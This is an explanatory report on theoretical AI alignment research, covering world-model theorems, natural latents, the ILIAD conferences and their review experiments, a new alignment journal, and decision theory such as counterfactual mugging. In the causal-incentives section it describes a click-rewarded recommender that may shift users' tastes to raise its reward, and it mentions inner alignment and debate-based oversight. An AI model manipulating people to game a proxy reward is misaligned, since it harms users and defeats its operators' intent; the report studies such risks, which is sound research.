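A perfect robot switches from red to green at $k = 3$, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must switch at the same place, because on each side of the switch, the worse bet is not within 10% of the better one. With $\delta = 0.5$ the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

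More tries give a better estimate. Let $P$ be the true probability. For goals of depth $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Ten tries need a depth of 21, since each try takes two steps and the button takes one. For the sticky door and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is then at most 0.153. With a hundred tries, it is at most 0.048. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if it meets the condition on goals that are long enough. But the model may leave out rare events. If a push opened the door only once in a thousand times, a hundred tries would still allow an error of about 0.003, three times the probability.

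Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities, so the result depends on goals with several steps.

The theorem also has limited implications for the agent's internal workings. The model comes from the agent's policy, meaning its answers to a large number of questions about goals. An enormous lookup table with the right answers would satisfy every condition. So the theorem shows that the information must be there in some form, but it can't distinguish a lookup table from an agent that plans. Richens and colleagues similarly note that they prove a world model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

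### What Cifuentes added

Santiago Cifuentes's paper removes two of these assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. If the robot could toss a coin to choose a button, it would succeed half the time whatever the value of $k$, since the two buttons' chances of success add up to 1. That is always at least half of the best possible success rate, so the robot would meet the condition for $\delta = 0.5$ on these goals, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half. A robot that meets this requirement has to favour one button whenever the odds are lopsided enough, and an observer can look for the value of $k$ at which its preference changes.

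Randomness still makes the estimate worse. With $N$ tries, Cifuentes's bound on the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta},$$

where $P$ is again the true probability. For the sticky door, a hundred tries and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that never acts at random. Cifuentes thinks this makes sense, since an agent that mixes its strategies can avoid learning exactly which is best.

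He then proves the same bound for agents that can't see the full state. Surprisingly, the bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals in the proof refer to real states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it ten times, whether or not it can tell that it has. Only the first choice, between the two buttons, requires intelligence, and the agent needs the right probability to make it well.

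Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and acknowledges that it depends on how he sets up the goals. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing would not need to know anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also break the theorem. He leaves open which probabilities one could recover in the more natural setting. It's also hard to see how a blind agent could come to satisfy the conditions, since it could not have learned the probability from its own observations. The extension to random behaviour is the more convincing of the two.

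*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) treats partly hidden worlds differently, and its result is closer to what one would expect. An agent that performs well in such a world must keep in memory a state it can use to predict what will happen, along with something like beliefs about what it can't see.

Cifuentes also proved that simpler goals are enough for the original conclusion, though only for agents that do not act at random. His goals have just two alternatives, such as "open the door on the next try" and "fail to open it $s$ times in a row". The ten-try goal, by contrast, is a list of 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures when written out in the formal language. Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof needs only a few such goals, but each one is very long.

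Two of these choices give a good estimate for the sticky door. The door opens on one try with probability 0.3, fails three times in a row with probability 0.343, and fails four times in a row with probability 0.240. So a perfect robot prefers three failures to one success, and one success to four failures. An observer can deduce from these two preferences alone that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

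### Natural latents

All this work on world models starts from a given set of world states. An AI might divide the world up differently, which would make its model hard for people to understand. John Wentworth's natural latents are an attempt to find variables that different minds could translate into each other's terms.

A latent is a variable that an observer does not see directly but uses to explain data. *Natural Latents* (2025) defines a latent as natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts of the data are independent once the latent is known. The second, redundancy, is that each part alone reveals the latent. In the paper's standard example, the parts are well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium and the latent is the temperature. Every chunk has the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide no information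 about the others.

Mediation can hold when redundancy fails, as an example with biased coins shows. Suppose that half the coins in a bag land heads 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. We draw one, flip it 200 times, and split the results into two equal halves. The type of coin mediates between the halves because they have only the coin in common. It is also very nearly redundant, since guessing the type from the majority in either half would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. With only two flips, one in each half, mediation still holds exactly. But redundancy fails, because one flip identifies the type only 70% of the time and the second flip adds information.

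*Natural Latents* shows that these conditions guarantee translation. The argument is simplest in the ideal case, where each half of the data fixes the latent exactly. Suppose Ann and Bob study the same data. The two halves are independent once Ann's latent is fixed, and Bob can read his latent from either half. With Ann's latent fixed, both halves must still give the same value for Bob's. Two independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant, so Ann's latent determines Bob's. If both latents are natural, each observer can translate the other's into their own. *Natural Latents* also argues that, without further constraints, no other latents guarantee this.

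Real latents usually meet the conditions only approximately, which leads to a problem that Dovetail offered its fellows. Suppose the coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1. A thousand flips of a nearly fair coin leave the bias uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way, and another thousand would narrow this further, so neither half determines the bias exactly. If we round the bias to the nearest ten percentage points, each half is usually enough to work out the rounded value. But rounding weakens mediation. Coins with biases of 48% and 53% both round to 50%, so even if we know the rounded value, the first thousand flips still help to predict the second.

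Wentworth and David Lorell posed the deterministic natural latents problem. Roughly, the problem is whether, whenever some latent approximately satisfies the conditions, there is another that each part of the data almost completely determines, with errors that are not much larger. If so, researchers could work with latents that are practically functions of the data, which are much easier to handle. Dovetail listed the problem as unsolved in its 2025 advertisement and suggested a comment by Harwood as a starting point. As of early October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether anyone has solved it.

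### Would such theorems make AI safer?

Dovetail's *Our research agenda* gives two reasons for thinking that they would. The first is about persuasion. Everyone who believes that powerful AI could destroy humanity believes it because of conceptual arguments. Many machine-learning engineers do not accept these arguments, which offer little guidance except to stop. Dovetail thinks many parts of them could become theorems, which might help developers proceed safely, governments justify regulation, and rival groups coordinate.

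The second reason is about design. Dovetail bets that whether an AI system is safe or dangerous depends largely on general features of its architecture, such as how strongly it optimises, whether it does so only within a limited domain, and how close it is to an ideal agent. It also bets that mathematics is a better way to understand these features than experiments on existing models, and that developers could apply the conclusions to the systems they build. Dovetail does not try to prove that any particular program is safe, which is a separate line of research.

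Richens and colleagues see a more direct use for their theorem. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the world to check an agent's plans, and an agent may come to understand its environment better than its supervisors do. They argue that if a capable agent must contain such a model, people could extract it, and the model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks.

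All of this assumes that the theorems apply to trained neural networks, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The world outside a laboratory does not have a short list of states with fixed probabilities, and nobody can check that a network does well on every goal in a large class. Richens and colleagues had the second problem in their own experiments, where every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. For such agents $\delta$ is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

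But their method worked anyway. They built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, and extracted world models with a simplified version of the procedure. The average error was low, and it was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, falling at about the rate in the theorem. So the method can extract an accurate model from an agent that does well on average, even if the agent fails badly in some cases. Richens and colleagues also point out that they assume only competence, which people can measure. Older theorems assume that an agent's preferences satisfy axioms of rationality, which current systems violate.

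This is a fair reply to the complaint about $\delta$, since a theorem can be a good guide even when its assumptions don't quite hold, but it is much weaker evidence about large networks. The experimenters had built the environment and knew all 20 states, so they knew which questions to ask. Nobody has a comparable list of states for a language model that browses the web. Dovetail told applicants that its theorems "should apply to ML systems", but the fellows' work so far does not test this on a trained network.

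Dovetail's argument about design concerns how a system works inside, so weaker assumptions would not be enough for it, because a lookup table can still pass the test that Richens and colleagues set. A post that Dovetail lists among its writings considers how to exclude such tables. A large enough table needs a longer program than one that computes the same answers, so a theorem about systems of limited size might rule it out.

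## The ILIAD conferences and their proceedings

The organizers of the ILIAD conferences invite more than a hundred people each summer to discuss mathematical approaches to alignment. The conferences take place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue owned by the team behind LessWrong. A 2023 workshop on singular learning theory was a forerunner of ILIAD, which also covers several other branches of theory, including agent foundations.

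### Three summers in Berkeley

| Year | Name | Dates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ILIAD | 28 August to 3 September | About 120 people attended |
| 2025 | ODYSSEY | 25 to 29 August | More than 100, according to the conference's website |
| 2026 | AENEID | 3 to 7 August | 150 to 200 planned |

The conferences are named after epic poems, and readers who took the first name for an acronym made up their own expansions. *Announcing ILIAD* called the 2024 meeting a five-day conference, although its dates span a week.

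Only the first attendance figure is at all precise. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) reported it in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, eight months after the event. A copy of the conference's website in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* describes ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference, in the past tense as a "100+ person conference", the same round number the organisers advertised beforehand. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* describes plans for more people in 2026, but actual attendance is unconfirmed as of early October. The conference may well have grown, but those plans are the only evidence.

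In all three announcements, the organisers offered free tickets, with help towards travel and accommodation for people who needed it. According to *Announcing ILIAD*, Lighthaven had beds in shared rooms for 60% of the participants in 2024. In the later announcements, the organisers warned that they might not be able to help everyone who asked.

Tickets were free, but people had to apply. When a disappointed applicant commented on the 2024 announcement, the organisers replied that they had received many more applications than they had places. Admission matters more at ILIAD than at most conferences because it is an unconference. Participants propose and lead the sessions, so the organisers shape the programme partly by choosing whom to admit.

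The organisers acknowledged in the first announcement that this much freedom "can be scary" and promised plenty of organised sessions for anyone who preferred them. They said participants could follow every track, one or two, or none.

### What the programme favours

In 2024 the organisers named five tracks and a leader for each.

| Track | Leader | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Jesse Hoogland | How the geometry of a network's parameter settings affects what it learns |
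| Computational mechanics | Paul Riechers | The internal states needed to predict a process |
| Agent foundations | Daniel Herrmann | How agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire |
| Causal incentives | Tom Everitt | Causal models of agents and what they have reason to influence |
| "How It All Fits Together" | John Wentworth | Where the field has come from and where it is going |

Causal incentives is the only one of the four technical subjects not yet covered, though Everitt co-authored the world-model theorem that Santiago Cifuentes extended at Dovetail. Researchers in this area draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, and use it to work out which things an agent would gain by influencing. Suppose a company rewards a video recommender for clicks. The recommendations affect both what people click on today and their tastes, which affect what they click on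 tomorrow. The diagram has a path from the recommender's decision through the users' tastes to its reward, so the recommender may have an incentive to change those tastes even though nobody asked it to. If the company instead scored each recommendation against a fixed record of the users' earlier tastes, that path would disappear.

*Announcing ILIAD* described the conference's theme as "ecumenical" and its goal as finding the "True Names" of alignment. Alignment researchers use this phrase for a mathematical definition that still captures the intended concept when a powerful system optimises for it. Clicks, for example, are a poor definition of what users want because a strong enough recommender will find ways to raise them that leave people worse off. It is hard to learn from weak systems whether a definition will hold up under strong optimisation, which is one reason to study the question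 mathematically.

Even so, two of the four technical tracks covered work on learning and prediction that people apply to trained neural networks. The example of computational mechanics on the conference's website is a post about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The post reports that a transformer's internal activity represents the beliefs an ideal predictor would hold about the process that generated its training data. Agent foundations itself was a smaller part of the conference.

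Agent foundations was one of five tracks in 2024, and three of the eleven speakers named in the announcement (Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Wentworth) work mainly on it. In 2025 and 2026 it was one of six named topics. These counts of headings and names suggest that its share of the conference was between a sixth and a little over a quarter, but participants run their own sessions, so the real share could be quite different. It also depends on how agent foundations is defined. Causal incentives is about agents too, and counting it would raise the 2024 share to two tracks out of five.

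*Announcing ILIAD2*, the notice for the 2025 meeting, listed the same four technical subjects as the year before and added debate and scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than the people or programs supervising them. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In a long calculation, for example, the honest debater could point to the line with the error, and the judge would need to check only that line. Theorists can study which kinds of question make honesty the winning strategy and how much work the judge has to do.

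Both additions are closer to what AI companies need for the systems they are building now. Scalable oversight can work without a general theory of agents if the supervisor can tell good answers from bad ones. The 2026 announcement repeated the list. Neither of the later announcements named track leaders, so it is harder to judge the programme's balance from them than from the first.

James Crutchfield, the physicist who pioneered computational mechanics, was listed as confirmed in the ILIAD announcements for both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 list also included Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theoretical alignment, and the ODYSSEY website lists Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute. In the 2023 dialogue about the field's future, Nora Ammann predicted that conferences and personal networks would reach senior scientists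 more reliably than open calls. Crutchfield's listing in both years fits her prediction, though interest in alignment conferences doesn't mean he works on alignment.

### Between the forum and the academic journal

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and the physicist Jess Riedel also wanted the conference to publish papers. In their 2025 post they argue that abstract and long-term alignment research lacks a good publication venue. Machine-learning conferences now accept a lot of safety work, but they favour near-term problems that experiments can address. Other work appears on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, or stays in private conversations.

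As a result, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel write, academics and alignment researchers have a low opinion of each other. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, reinvent existing ideas and ignore their strongest critics. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, care too much about credentials and won't abandon approaches that have failed. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see a good deal of truth in both sets of complaints. A forum post can get comments within hours from anyone interested, but nobody has to read it carefully. A journal has at least a couple of people read a paper carefully, often months after submission, but its readers usually learn only that the paper was accepted.

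They also hoped a journal could help a field form, as they think journals did for game theory and cybernetics after an initial conference. These examples are rather weak evidence, because people forget the fields that founded a journal and faded anyway. Dovetail's experience suggests that a lack of venues is only part of the difficulty. Alex Altair's first fellows published no papers because they had no results to report.

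The first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* contains nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The editors had worried that too few people would submit, but enough did, and they were happy with the general quality. The issue took them about eight months, which they called "silly", especially for people who expect powerful AI soon. They thought two months should be the maximum.

The editors had no experience of running reviews, found the work a heavy burden on top of their main jobs, and struggled to apply a consistent standard. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the editors assigned at random. The conference covers algebraic geometry, decision theory and physics, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

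The editors changed almost everything about the review process for the second issue. They set a soft deadline of 25 June 2025, exactly two months before ODYSSEY, and invited researchers with provisionally accepted papers to give featured talks there. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, their plan rested on the idea that researchers' time is the scarcest resource in academic publishing.

- Useful reviews would earn about $200 and excellent ones about $400, whether or not they were favourable.
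- One reviewer of each accepted paper would earn another $100 for writing a second abstract to go beside the authors' own.
- Submissions would be public during review, and anyone could send in an unsolicited review and be paid for it if it was useful.
- Reviewers would begin anonymously and discuss the paper with its authors in private. Those who wished could sign the second abstract at the end.

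Authors could send manuscripts in any format, even Microsoft Word, and could publish the same work elsewhere before or afterwards.

The second abstract, written by the reviewers, is the most original part of the plan. A reviewer who has spent two days on a proof knows which assumptions the result depends on most and who would benefit from reading the paper, but normally only the authors and the editor learn this. The editors wanted reviewers to write the abstract they wished they had read first.

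They also defined the issue's scope loosely, asking whether a topic was worth studying and whether another venue could review it substantially better, which ruled out most work on interpreting neural networks. When a reader asked about a paper that would classify definitions of "agent", Riedel said they would love to see one. He cared less about whether it was new than whether at least a few researchers would find it much more useful than what they already had.

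### Two of the ODYSSEY papers

In April 2026, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues published in *An Alignment Journal* the double abstracts of three of the accepted papers. One of these papers clearly belongs to agent foundations. In it, Abram Demski returns to the problem of when an agent can trust later versions of itself, which he continued to work on after MIRI closed his team.

Demski's paper is about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested judging such rules partly by reflective consistency, meaning roughly whether an agent that follows the rule would choose to keep following it.

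Ordinary rules can fail this test. Suppose an excellent predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times \$100 = \$4{,}950$$

on average, and being the other sort is worth nothing. But an agent that has already seen tails, and considers only what it can still gain, will keep its $100. If it knows this beforehand, it has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. UDT avoids the problem by choosing the plan that looked best before the coin landed, and sticking to it.

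That doesn't prove that UDT is always reflectively consistent. Someone could invent a problem that pays $1 million to any agent that deletes its copy of UDT, and every agent that cared about money would delete it. Demski therefore needs to say which decision problems are fair. Roughly, a fair problem rewards or penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He formalises this by dividing the world into the agent's interior, its boundary and its environment.

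Fairness in his sense also requires that the agent can communicate with itself. An agent that wants its later self to turn left could rewrite that self to do so, or leave it a message advising it to. If the agent is certain that it will follow its own advice, the message achieves everything the rewriting would. Demski's first theorem is, roughly, that in certain fair problems a UDT agent that trusts itself in this way never strictly prefers to modify itself. His second theorem gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling.

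Daniel Herrmann, who led the agent foundations track in 2024, wrote the reviewer's abstract. He thinks the definition of fairness may be the more important contribution, because researchers can hardly compare decision theories while they disagree about which problems are fair. But the theorems need strong assumptions, and he warns that readers who want surprising mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". The framework assumes that different instances of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. It also treats two copies that see different things as equivalent to one agent that might see either, which suits UDT better than its rivals.

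Herrmann's caveats matter for the larger question of self-modification, because a real system that rewrites itself may produce a successor that reasons differently, and it isn't obvious that the two would recognise each other as instances of one agent. In his abstract, Demski presents the work as a new attempt after earlier proofs whose assumptions he also found too strong. Progress here seems to consist largely of finding out which assumptions the result needs, much as it does for Dovetail's fellows.

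*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) examines when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its output for one input reveals almost nothing about its output for another.

In a very wide network, the signals that two inputs produce at a given layer are approximately normal random variables. Call them $u$ and $v$, scale them to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Each unit passes its signal through an activation function $\sigma$, and the next layer takes weighted sums of the results. In the simplest set-up, the correlation at the next layer is

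$$\rho' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)^2]}.$$

For outputs to be independent, the correlation has to fall to zero and stay there. When $\rho = 0$, the numerator equals the square of the average value of $\sigma$, so it is zero only if that average is zero. The popular activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has an average of about 0.40, so even unrelated signals have a correlation of 0.32 at the next layer. Subtracting 0.40 from the function's output solves the problem.

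| Correlation at one layer | Next layer, ReLU | Next layer, shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

With the shifted function, a correlation of 0.5 drops below 0.05 after ten layers, while with plain ReLU it gradually rises towards 1. A straight line through zero also averages zero, but it leaves the correlation at 0.5 at every layer. This is why the paper's condition has two parts: the outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero.

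The paper uses this result to restate a conjecture by ARC about how far people can hope to explain neural networks. A network with 20 inputs, each either $-1$ or $1$, has about a million possible input combinations. Suppose it has 10 outputs. If the network behaves like a random function and each output is negative half the time, about 1,000 of those combinations should make all ten outputs negative. The chance that none does is about $e^{-1024}$. If none did, it would be reasonable to suspect that something in the network's structure was responsible.

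The conjecture is that such a reason always exists and is short enough to check. More exactly, there would be a fast procedure for checking a proposed explanation of a given network. Every network with the rare property would have a reasonably short explanation that passes the check, while 99% of random networks would have none. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept some networks that lack the property, as long as they make up no more than 1% of random networks.

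ARC had stated its conjecture for random reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that can run backwards, but neural networks are closer to the systems people want to explain. If the conjecture holds for them, it gives interpretability research a concrete target, since a full explanation of a network ought to account for surprising facts of this kind. The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true. It also notes that the outputs may be as close to independent as would be ideal for the argument only in networks of exponentially large width, because the remaining dependence shrinks only in inverse proportion to the width. The anonymous reviewer called the result "a fairly straightforward extension" of existing theory, but a useful one.

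The third paper, *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, describes a network that can divide a fixed capacity between circuits for single tasks and general circuits, which help with all tasks but use more capacity. Up to a certain network size, the best choice is to use all the capacity for single-task circuits. Above that size, general circuits suddenly take a large share. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, points out that nothing in the model learns and that the paper never explains why the change is so abrupt.

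These examples are a good argument for the second abstract. All three describe limitations that a reader would otherwise need hours to find. The editors had expected to argue with authors over the wording, but very few arguments occurred. The editors chose these three to show off the format, so readers can infer little from them about the quality or subjects of the other papers.

### From the proceedings to a journal

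It is unconfirmed whether the second issue ever appeared in finished form. In March 2026 the conference's website, as preserved by Longterm Wiki, directed visitors to the submissions on OpenReview, a peer-review site that many machine-learning conferences use. In April, more than seven months after ODYSSEY, the editors had still not paid the reviewers. They said the first round of reviews had come in promptly but replies after the conference had been slow. The 2026 conference announcement contained no call for papers.

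In early 2026 Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, formerly a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, announced a larger project, a permanent journal, in a post also called *An Alignment Journal*. They presented the ILIAD conferences as a precursor. They aimed to publish papers about a month after submission, although they did not expect to manage this at first. They also listed ways the project could do harm, such as wasting researchers' time or becoming a bottleneck for people chasing status, and promised to publish figures on its speed and on authors' satisfaction.

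Readers disagreed about what the journal should cover. One reader, who thinks most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy. The organisers found this hard to answer and suggested that someone compile examples of papers they should want. Another reader thought "theoretical AI safety" was a better name for the subject, because much foundational work is not about giving AI human values. That reader was studying which kinds of system would be safe even without human values.

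The journal will keep the second abstract and raise the pay considerably. Riedel and colleagues give this example of a scale:

| Part of the fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Basic fee | $100, plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | Doubles the basic fee |
| Each week before a four-week deadline | $100 |
| Writing the reviewer's abstract | $300 |

A reviewer who submits a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. One who submits an excellent review two weeks early and also writes the abstract would earn $1,500. The editors think an average of about $3,000 per paper, compared with roughly $850 for ODYSSEY, is reasonable because the research behind a typical American paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000.

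Paying reviewers may attract people who would otherwise ignore an unknown journal, and the editors hope it will lead some researchers to review more. *An Alignment Journal* acknowledges that payment also creates problems. Reviewers may argue over whether their work was excellent, and editors may be tempted to favour their friends. Outsiders may see the payments as another way for researchers to profit from charitable money. Some of the best-qualified people, such as staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, cannot accept payment, though the journal plans to let them choose a charity instead. The slow follow-up at ODYSSEY suggests that the journal should also pay for promptness in the later stages, which its example scale does not do.

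Unlike the *Proceedings*, the journal will be the final place of publication, so authors cannot publish the same paper elsewhere. That should give it more weight with universities, but it also means early authors must risk a good paper on a journal with no reputation.

The journal had its leadership in place when *The Alignment Journal*, a later announcement, appeared in 2026. Eight senior editors decide on papers and policy. They include Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and Daniel Murfet, who applies singular learning theory to neural networks. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The journal has funding for its first year. It operates under the legal umbrella of PrincInt, which also hosts Iliad, but expects to become an independent nonprofit.

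Its scope suits theorists, because a paper must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Editors will reject benchmark papers without review. They will also reject reports of what someone found inside a model, unless the report includes a formal claim about what such findings can establish. On the list of ten favoured topics, agent foundations shares an entry with decision theory and game theory, while moral philosophy has its own. Agent foundations has about the same prominence at the conferences.

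The journal would also like more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise something, if the authors can explain the failure. Alfred Harwood's list of problems with the internal model principle, which became a blog post at Dovetail, seems to be that kind of work. The journal will also accept explanatory and synthetic writing if it is insightful enough, whereas many academic venues insist on new results. Authors would still have to put their work into a form that an academic preprint server accepts.

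Early in the year, the organisers said submissions would open in April at the earliest. By the later announcement, they were only beginning to invite selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. As of 7 October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the journal has opened to general submissions or published its first paper.

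## The Agent Foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon

At ILIAD, agent foundations is one of about six subjects. A smaller series of meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh covers nothing else.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for applications | 19 January 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
| Deadline | 26 January | 12 January |
| Conference | 3 to 7 March | 2 to 6 March |
| Places | 30 to 40 | About 35 |

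Gietelink Oldenziel, who also organises ILIAD, helped write both calls. The earlier one, *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, gave people a week to apply and six weeks to get to Pittsburgh. Attendance was free, and the organisers provided lunch and dinner but couldn't help with travel or accommodation. They invited talks and papers, and authors could publish the same papers elsewhere. Iliad issued the later call, *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, which gave people more than five weeks to apply and did not mention papers.

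The 2026 call describes that meeting as the third in the series, which implies that the 2025 meeting went ahead and that there was an earlier one. The first was probably in 2023, because someone commented under the 2025 call that "the 2023 conference was great". This evidence is thin, since the commenter could have meant one of two other alignment meetings that Gietelink Oldenziel advertised in 2023, both about how neural networks learn. His posts from that year don't include a call for an agent foundations conference, so if there was one, it may have been by invitation. The first meeting's date, place and organisers are unconfirmed.

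As of early October 2026, it is also unconfirmed whether the 2026 meeting took place as planned and whether either meeting led to recordings or papers. One reader asked in 2025 whether the sessions would be recorded and got no answer in the comments. No meeting is confirmed for 2027, but it may be too early for an announcement, since the organisers announced the last two meetings in January and December.

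### What the participants come to discuss

The 2025 call lists 17 possible topics and the 2026 call six broader ones. Most of them belong to one of five groups.

Decision theory has the most entries in the 2025 list, including a comparison of its causal, evidential and logical versions. Suppose two copies of the same program run in separate rooms, and each can either take $1 for itself or have $3 sent to the other. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Neither copy's action affects the other's choice, so both take the $1. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its action as evidence of what the other copy will do. If one copy sends the money, the other almost certainly does too, so both send it and both get $3. Under logical decision theory, both also send the money, but because each agent chooses as if it were setting the program's output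 everywhere the program runs.

The last two can disagree when a correlation has another source. If a gene made people both enjoy chess and fall ill, giving up chess would be evidence of good health but wouldn't make anyone healthier. A simple evidential agent would give it up anyway, while a logical agent would keep playing.

Agents that can't communicate may still cooperate if each can predict the other, as the two copies do. Researchers call this acausal trade. The 2025 call also includes a joking instruction to participants to "never give in to acausal blackmail", the hostile version. In acausal blackmail, one agent threatens another only because it predicts that the other will give in, so nobody has a reason to threaten an agent that reliably refuses.

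Another group of topics concerns reasoning with limited computation. Textbook probability assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and is therefore never unsure about arithmetic, but real reasoners often are. It seems sensible to give a distant digit of $\pi$ a 10% chance of being 7 until someone works it out, even though the digit isn't random. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed at MIRI in 2016, assigns such probabilities by treating them as prices in a market. It requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Bounded optimality is a related idea about action. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. This standard takes time limits into account, since a chess program that finds the best move only after its time has run out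 will lose.

In learning theory, the 2025 call lists infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator developed for agents that are too small to describe the whole world. Ordinary Bayesian learning works best when one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but such an agent may have no complete hypothesis that is true. An infra-Bayesian agent can work with a set of probabilities and plan for the worst of them. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, it values a ticket that pays $1 on heads and a ticket that pays $1 on tails at 40 cents each.

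On causality, the hard cases are those where the agent's own code rules out the alternative action. The program that chose between a $5 note and a $10 note went wrong because, in logic, any "if" statement is true when its condition is false. A good theory of logical counterfactuals would explain what it means for a program to consider an action that it provably won't take.

The topics on abstraction include natural latents and ontological crises. An ontological crisis could occur if an agent designed to protect solid objects learned that they are mostly empty space. The agent would have to decide what its goal refers to in the new theory, and its designer would want to predict that decision.

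One reader of the 2025 call asked whether the topics would relate only to existential risks. Judging by the list, they would not have to. Only the entry on inner alignment is specifically about a danger in trained AI systems, which is that a system may acquire a goal other than the one its makers trained it for. The other topics would make sense to a philosopher or an economist with no interest in AI.

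### Counterfactual mugging

The coin toss in the discussion of Demski's paper is a standard test case for decision theories. Vladimir Nesov described it on LessWrong in 2009 and called it counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is therefore worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but costs $100 once the coin has landed tails.

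The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Suppose it is right with probability $q$, whatever the agent's policy. A payer then expects $5{,}000q - 50$ dollars, and a refuser expects $5{,}000(1-q)$ because the predictor sometimes mistakes it for a payer. Paying is the better policy whenever $q$ is above 0.505.

Causal and evidential decision theory give different answers in the case of the two copies but the same answer here. In their usual forms, both require the agent to take account of what it has seen before it chooses. Once it knows the coin landed tails, paying neither causes a reward nor provides evidence of one, so under both theories it should refuse.

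Updateless decision theory, the UDT of Demski's paper, tells it to pay. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy $\pi$, which gives an action for every observation it might make, and evaluates the policy with the probabilities it had at the start:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_w P(w)\,U(\pi, w).$$

Here $w$ is a way the world could be, $P(w)$ is its initial probability, and $U(\pi,w)$ is how well the policy $\pi$ does in $w$. When the agent observes something, it looks up what $\pi^*$ prescribes and does it.

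An updateless agent can still use evidence, for example by following the policy "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain". For most decisions it acts exactly as an ordinary agent would, because what it would do after one observation doesn't affect its payoff after another. Its expected utility is then a sum of separate parts, one for each observation, and it can maximise each part on its own. In counterfactual mugging the sum doesn't split this way, because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

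The main objection is that the agent knows the coin landed tails, so no choice it makes now can get it any of the $10,000. If a rational agent makes the best of the situation it is in, it should keep its $100.

Defenders of UDT reply that every agent that sees tails could make the same argument, and that agents that accept it do worse on average. Before the toss, an agent that expected to refuse would also want to bind itself to pay. It seems odd for a correct theory of rational choice to advise an agent to stop following it.

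Critics can accept all this and still refuse. If someone offered $1 million to anyone who took a pill that made them irrational for a day, taking it might be rational, but their behaviour the next day would not be. So the disagreement is about whether a decision theory should assess policies or single acts. The defenders' argument seems more convincing as advice to someone designing an agent, who has to settle its policy before any coin lands, than as advice to a person who has just seen tails.

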